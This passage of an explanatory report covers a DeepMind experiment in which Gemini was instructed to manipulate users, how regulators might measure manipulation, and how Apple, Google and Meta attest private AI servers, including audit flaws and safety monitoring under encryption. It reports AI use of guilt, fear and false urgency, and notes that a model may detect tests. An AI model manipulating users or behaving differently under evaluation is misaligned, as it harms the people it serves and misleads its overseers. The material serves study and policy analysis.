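The most detailed public attempt to measure manipulation is the Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people mentioned earlier, published in March 2026. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, for example on a new law or on which of two invented funds to invest in. They then learned more about the subject, rated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition.

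The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. One group read cards with one-sided information. A second talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them and instructions not to deceive them or make things up. The third talked to the same model with instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The table gives the share of people who switched to the side the cards or the model favoured, among those who started on the other side.

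| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI's advantage over the cards was largest in finance. It did worse in health, perhaps partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. People also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health, which may be due to its safety training. A company that tested its assistant only on food supplements could badly underestimate how much it might influence decisions about investments.

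Opinions also changed more than actions. In the policy experiments, 34% of people who read the cards were willing to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the AI. The share who gave up part of a bonus for the cause did not clearly differ.

For the policy conversations only, the researchers then counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one of the tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Such replies were more than three times as common with the instructions, yet the model changed about the same share of minds, since the gap between 46% and 49% could easily be chance.

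People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

The counts are uncertain. Another AI model did the counting, and it was right 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human judges only 57% of the time on a harder set, made up largely of borderline replies. The human judgements were also unreliable. When experts labelled a small sample of these replies, their agreement with ordinary people was no better than chance, and their agreement with the AI was only slightly better. If experts and ordinary people can't agree on whether a sentence is manipulative, a company accused of manipulation can use that disagreement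 in its defence.

### Counting tactics or measuring outcomes

A regulator enforcing Article 5 could look for manipulative tactics or measure what happens to users, and the two methods can give different results. In the policy experiments, one version of the AI used more than three times as many manipulative tactics as the other, but there was almost no difference in how often they changed people's minds.

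Counting tactics is cheaper, and a company can do it before releasing a model, so before anyone gets hurt. But the count misses any tactic that isn't on the list. In Joan's case, it would include the lie about Friday as false urgency but miss the choice of a Sunday night, which matches none of the eight tactics. A company could also remove the appeals to guilt and fear, pass the test, and keep a chatbot that influences people just as much.

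Regulators who test AI systems on simulated users may also overestimate how often those systems use manipulative tactics on real people. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies containing a tactic more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% with instructions to manipulate and from 8.8% to 22.3% without them.

Measuring outcomes avoids the argument over what counts as a tactic, but it doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice. In the finance experiments, 62% of people switched funds after talking to a model instructed not to deceive them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people engage with the details. A regulator who looked only at how many people changed their minds might penalise the systems that explain things best.

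Outcomes also vary by country. The results from India differed from the British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. None of the three countries is in the European Union, so a European regulator would probably have to run its own experiments. Even those could not test for significant harm, the condition that Joan's case fails on, because no ethical researcher would inflict it on volunteers. That evidence has to come from real users, usually after they have been harmed.

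Article 5 in effect requires both kinds of evidence. This protects a company whose chatbot persuades people with fair arguments, because it has used no forbidden technique. But it also lets a guilty company escape by rebutting either kind. The regulator's best source of evidence is probably the company's own experiments, such as a comparison between the plain offer and the Sunday message, which the AI Office can demand to see. However, a company that expects this demand may decide not to run the comparison.

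Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by regulating how companies build assistants. For example, they could require a separation like the one proposed earlier for shopping assistants, so that the software that times subscription offers to Joan never receives her messages. An inspector could check that without judging her state of mind. However, the software could then no longer detect that she was paying for a plan she hardly used and offer her a cheaper one.

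## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and what can be verified from outside

To confirm that a company's servers can't misuse a user's messages, an inspector first has to know which software the servers are running. With most AI services, outsiders can't find this out. Even if the company publishes its software, they can't tell whether the servers run the published version or a modified one. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone, and designed it so that the phone can check that a server is running the published software before sending it any data.

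End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, because only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains that this doesn't work for chatbots because the company is usually the recipient. A model has to read a user's question about her biopsy in order to answer it. Apple therefore tried to design Private Cloud Compute so that its servers could process the question without anyone at Apple being able to read it.

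### What Apple set out to guarantee

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses Joan's data only to answer her request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in an error log.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technology enforces the limits, and the system doesn't depend on outside components that might leak data.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers have no special way in, even during an emergency.
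4. Non-targetability: nobody can go after Joan's data in particular without attacking the whole system, which other people would be likely to notice.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers really run it.

Without the last requirement, users would have to take Apple's word that it met the others. In an ordinary data centre, an engineer investigating a fault might copy thousands of users' requests. Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of its Private Cloud Compute servers, which can export only a fixed set of technical data. Researchers can examine the software to confirm that those tools are missing.

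### One request, step by step

Suppose Joan asks her iPhone to summarise a long email thread from her hospital, and the model on the phone isn't up to it.

1. The phone prepares a request containing the emails and the choice of model. It adds a single-use token, which proves that the request comes from a legitimate user without revealing which one. Apple signs these tokens without seeing what is on them, rather like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
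2. The phone contacts Apple through a relay run by another company. The relay knows Joan's internet address but can't read her request, and Apple never sees her address. Apple's system suggests a small group of available servers.
3. The phone checks each server's remote attestation. This contains a fingerprint of the server's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. A security chip in the server signs the attestation with a key that nobody can copy out of the chip. The phone checks the signature and looks for a matching fingerprint in a public log.
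4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can open it. If none passed, it sends nothing.
5. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. Whenever a server restarts, it also discards the key to its own disk, so that anything left there by mistake becomes unreadable.

The public log in step 3 is a transparency log, which means Apple can add entries but can't remove them without being detected. Suppose a government secretly ordered Apple to copy every request that mentioned a certain drug. Apple could write software to do this, but phones would not send data to servers running it unless Apple put that software's fingerprint in the log, where anyone could find it. A court order for stored chats, like the one OpenAI received, would produce nothing, because Private Cloud Compute doesn't store chats.

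The log makes bad software hard to hide, but doesn't stop Apple from running it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a new fingerprint, so a bad version could run for that long before outsiders could examine it. To encourage them to look, Apple offers rewards for important findings, publishes some of the source code and provides tools for running a copy of the server software on a Mac.

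Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers, as in step 2, limits the damage if an attacker takes over one server. Suppose Apple had 1,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for ten of them. The attacker's server could open at most about 1% of all requests. If Joan sent 20 a day, that would be about 73 of hers in a year. The attacker couldn't direct Joan's requests to that server, but might recognise any that arrived, since hiding her internet address doesn't remove her name from her emails.

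### Renting servers from Google

At first Apple controlled the whole system, including the chips. In June 2026 it began moving some of the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning, to Google's data centres, where the servers use Nvidia, Intel and Google chips. Apple still runs its own servers, according to InfoQ (2026).

This makes Joan's privacy depend on more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions. Apple lists every Google machine in the system in an append-only ledger, similar to its software log, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine. For components that could leak data, it also requires evidence that rests on chips from at least two independent makers. If each maker had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of supplying a compromised chip, both would do so only one time in a million. The chances might not be independent, though,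 because one government could pressure both makers.

Google can't replace the software by itself, because iPhones accept only software that Apple has approved. The two companies also built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath Apple's, so that outsiders can inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). But Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period, so the first requests sent to Google's data centres had weaker protection than the full design provides.

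### Google's and Meta's versions

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute* says the system helps Pixel phones make timely suggestions and summarise recordings. The main difference from Apple's design is who checks the servers. A Pixel phone encrypts its request with a key built into its software. Google's own key store will decrypt the request only for a server that has a permit from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation, and the phone relies on that check.

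Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design of Private AI Compute, which took ten consultants a total of 100 working days. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but can't protect them if "Google, as a whole organization, decides" to expose their data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false permit. The auditors considered this power unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the model and could build a leak into them.

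Apple also designs chips, so it could build a leak into them too. But that takes years of planning, while a false permit could take an afternoon and need not leave any public trace. Apple's design blocks this easier method. Google publishes fingerprints of its server software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations in a later release. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* calls the audit of the first release a "foundational step".

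Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have an AI summarise unread messages or suggest how to word a reply. It is closer to Apple's system because the app itself checks the server's attestation. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log, so Meta can't quietly edit it. But Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the log as a simple list without the mathematical structure that would expose tampering, which means users have to trust Cloudflare.

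| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server | The user's phone | Google's own systems | The user's app |
| Who publishes the log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can inspect | Server software, within 90 days | Software fingerprints, with more planned | Code, but not models or their instructions |

The Google column describes the system as it was in November 2025.

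Some of a user's data can also leave a protected server for legitimate reasons. If Joan asks WhatsApp's AI about new treatments for a rare cancer, it may search the web. It then sends up to five queries of at most 100 characters each to Meta in readable form, and Meta passes them to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach her identity to them, and she can see each query afterwards or turn searching off.

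### When a valid attestation meant little

Meta also commissioned audits from two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, before releasing its system. Heise's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities in the two audits, 21 found by NCC Group and 28 by Trail of Bits, which rated eight of them as high severity.

Several of these flaws would have let an attacker read messages while the app's check still succeeded. In one case, the server loaded a settings file after the chip had taken the software's fingerprint. A dishonest Meta employee could have added a line to that file to make the server load extra software and copy every message. The fingerprint would not have changed, so Joan's phone would have accepted the server.

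Another flaw was that the app accepted old attestations, because it didn't send the server a fresh random number to include in its reply. An attacker who broke into one server, even briefly, could have kept its attestation and encryption keys, and a fake server anywhere could then have presented them to users indefinitely. The system also relied on each server to report which security updates it had installed, although an attacker who controlled an outdated server could have falsified that report.

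Meta fixed all three flaws. In total, it resolved 16 issues fully and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the flaws lay in how Meta built the system rather than in the general approach, but that other companies are likely to make similar mistakes.

The audits are good evidence that outside inspection works, since the auditors found serious flaws before any user could be harmed by them. But Joan could not have found any of the 28 issues Trail of Bits reported by looking at her phone, because verification in practice takes expert effort, in this case 12 weeks of work.

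### Who still has to be trusted

Every attestation depends on a key that the chip's maker created or certified. A maker that wanted to cheat, or was forced to by its government, could certify a fake chip that signs false attestations. Meta's security plan treats collusion with its chip makers as out of scope, so it has no defence against this.

Private cloud systems also depend on the physical security of their servers. In 2025 researchers published attacks on the protections in AMD processors, which Meta uses, and Intel processors, which Apple's Google-based servers use. With physical access to a machine, the researchers could interfere with data as it travelled between the processor and memory. In some cases they could extract the keys that sign attestations, which would let an ordinary computer pass for a protected one. The chip makers replied that their protections were not designed to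 withstand this kind of physical attack.

That answer is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if it is the company that owns the data centre, because its staff can open the machines. Some of the defences are therefore procedural. Apple photographs its servers' components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the server arrives. Meta publishes a list of the processors its system may use, so a key stolen from an AMD chip that isn't on the list shouldn't work.

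Somebody also has to read the logs. Meta releases a new version of its basic server software about once a week, and only "eligible researchers" can get it. Ideally, they would rebuild each version from its source code to confirm that the fingerprint matches, but Trail of Bits says that making this fully possible remains difficult. Users rely on a small number of specialists to keep doing tedious work, often for little reward. A classified network would have no public log for them to read.

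Finally, Joan has to trust her phone. It checks the servers, so an update that skipped the check would make all the other protections useless. The phone also handles her messages before it encrypts them. Sullivan (2026), in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence*, reports that the upgraded assistant needs deep access to personal data that Apple had walled off for years. iPhone owners already had to trust Apple's phone software, but more now depends on that trust.

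### What the chatbot companies offer

The companies with the strongest models have moved more slowly, and their newest protections are for businesses. On 25 November 2026 OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which keeps customers' data encrypted and isolated while a model processes it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, says the company is trying it with a small group of business customers. OpenAI hasn't announced a price.

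OpenAI has only a long-term plan to encrypt ordinary ChatGPT users' chats so that even OpenAI cannot access them. It described this plan in November 2025, during its dispute with The New York Times. A few months earlier, Tinfoil (2025), which sells private AI services, had argued that a private ChatGPT would require OpenAI to open its infrastructure to auditors and users. Tinfoil has an interest in saying so, but Apple reached much the same conclusion about its own system.

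Anthropic announced a different arrangement for businesses, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026. According to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated warnings about misuse go to them without an Anthropic employee looking at anything. This gives customers control of the stored records but doesn't by itself let them check what happens on Anthropic's servers while Claude is answering.

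Anthropic has also researched systems more like Apple's. Its paper *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives model security as one of two main reasons for such systems. Hardware that stops an employee from reading Joan's messages can also stop a thief from copying the model, so AI companies have a selfish reason to build it.

Smaller services vary widely. According to the podcast Own Your Mind, Venice's standard private mode hides who is asking, but the company that owns the computers can still read the question and only promises not to keep it. Venice added hardware-protected modes in March 2026. Developers who want to build their own service can use OpenPCC, a free, open-source framework (InfoQ, 2025). Users can learn very little from the word "private" on a website, so when comparing such services they should ask whether their own device checks the server before sending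 anything.

### Alternatives that need less trust

The simplest alternative is to run the model on Joan's own phone, so that her messages never leave it. She pays nothing per question, though each one uses some battery, but the model is weaker. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. At half a byte each, three billion parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A trillion would take up 500 gigabytes, far more than a phone can hold in memory. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged that the large models Apple wanted to use were impractical on battery-powered devices. Phones and small models have improved since then, but Apple still sends its hardest tasks to a data centre.

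Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on Joan's question without decrypting it and return an encrypted answer that only her phone could read. She wouldn't have to trust the chip maker or the data centre with her data. But Anderson and colleagues say the best methods are too slow for AI by "many orders of magnitude". If encryption made the computation 10,000 times slower, an answer that now takes three seconds would take more than eight hours.

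Another method, multi-party computation, splits the work between several companies so that none of them sees the question unless enough of them collude. The auditors consider this infeasible for AI too. Both methods can handle small jobs, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

A cryptographic proof of inference would let Joan check which model answered her question, but it wouldn't hide the question from the company. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model and attaches to each answer a proof that this model produced it from her question. Her phone could check the proof quickly without seeing the model. This would catch a company that advertised its best model and secretly used a cheaper one, or switched to one trained to favour a sponsor.

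Producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so it isn't yet practical for everyday use of the largest models. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the proof would have to cover those random choices too. Otherwise, a company could generate 50 answers and send the one that best suited an advertiser, with a valid proof that its model wrote it. Attestation can give similar assurance with much less computation by including the model in the server's fingerprint, but it depends on the chip being trustworthy.

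For now, anyone who wants a top model and some technical protection for their data has to use protected hardware and accept the trust it requires.

### Does privacy hide abuse?

A system that prevents anyone from reading people's chats with an AI also hides requests for help with a cyberattack or a murder. OpenAI's reviewers banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. If her chats had been sealed, the reviewers could not have read them before deciding on the ban, and the victims' families would have had a harder time finding out what ChatGPT had told her.

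Even in a sealed system, the model can refuse dangerous requests, and a second model on the same protected server can check inputs and outputs. But these safeguards work best on one conversation at a time. Someone planning an attack could spread 40 innocent-looking questions over a month, and a server that doesn't keep requests can't connect them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

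The companies have responded differently. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic decided to keep business customers' data for 30 days if they used its strongest models. It later offered them the alternative described above. OpenAI is testing Private Safety Processing, software that looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the text. Meta's protected servers may also use models to classify messages, but Meta designed them so that it can't learn the results, even by watching how much data passes between the machines.

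OpenAI's approach is an example of structured transparency, which means letting an overseer learn one fact and nothing else. Airports do this with sniffer dogs, which let staff check a suitcase for explosives without seeing its other contents. If Joan's hospital used OpenAI's system and an employee seemed to be researching toxins, OpenAI would receive a warning about the type of misuse. The hospital would hold the conversations and could investigate.

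An analyst quoted in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), from the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, thinks OpenAI's design for detecting misuse without retaining enterprise data is feasible but hard to verify. The analyst also points out that software can't detect a pattern over time without storing some information. Customers would therefore want to know what it stores and for how long. OpenAI could let outsiders check by running the software on attested servers and publishing its code.

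They would also need to check which questions the overseer can ask. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 well-chosen ones can distinguish between about a million possibilities, enough to pick out one person in a large city. A government might also want to replace "Is this user making a weapon?" with "Is this user pregnant?", which likewise needs only one answer, so the system's safety depends on the rules for changing the question.

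Exceptions can weaken the protection too. OpenAI's plan for encrypted ChatGPT conversations would still let automated systems pass serious cases to a small team of people, according to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025). This might be a sensible compromise, but it would mean some people at OpenAI could still access some chats. It would matter to users whether they could see how broad the exception was and whether the company could widen it unnoticed.

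The objection is strongest for the most capable models, which might give an attacker help they couldn't get elsewhere. Monitoring weaker models achieves less, because a determined criminal can run a similar one at home. It seems reasonable to completely seal the server that summarises Joan's hospital emails, but to require at least a narrow warning signal from a server whose model could help someone design a pathogen.

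### What attestation can't show

The model on the server could still persuade Joan to take out a bad loan, even if the chips work as claimed, researchers read every entry in the log, and only she can see her messages.

Attestation shows which software ran and who could read the data, but not how the model will behave. Joan's phone still supplies the model with her information. The WhatsApp app, for instance, sends the conversation history with every new request because the server doesn't store it. If that history shows that Joan panics about money at the end of the month, the model can use this against her just as well on a protected server, where nobody else can see the conversation.

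In Meta's system, outsiders can't even examine the models and their standing instructions, which are the most relevant parts. The log contains fingerprints of both, but Meta keeps the contents private. If Meta instructed the model to favour a certain bank, researchers could see that the instructions had changed on a particular day, but not what the new ones were.

Publishing a model's instructions, as xAI did with Grok's, would help more if an attested server proved that the model was using them. But the instructions wouldn't reveal a preference that came from the model's training. If the model were published as well, researchers would still have to test it, because nobody can yet determine from its billions of numbers whether it will manipulate people.

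Private systems make some tests more meaningful. Attestation can confirm that the model an auditor tested last week is the one Joan is using today. A server that can't identify its users can't behave better for an auditor's account, although a model might still detect a test from the wording of the questions. A company that never receives Joan's chats also can't train its next model on them to learn what works on people like her, but it could still learn this from her ratings if the app collects them separately.

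Fully sealed systems make some kinds of research harder. Anthropic's researchers could look for signs of lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations only because the company had them. With a sealed system, they would have to ask users to donate their chats, and people who don't realise that an assistant has manipulated them have no reason to volunteer.

Joan might have the only evidence. If she switched the feature on beforehand, WhatsApp can produce a report on her phone containing what she sent to the protected server, what it replied and the attestation of the software that ran. She could then give a regulator the exact words that led her to take the loan and proof of which software produced them. The regulator would still have to decide whether those words were manipulation or just bad advice.
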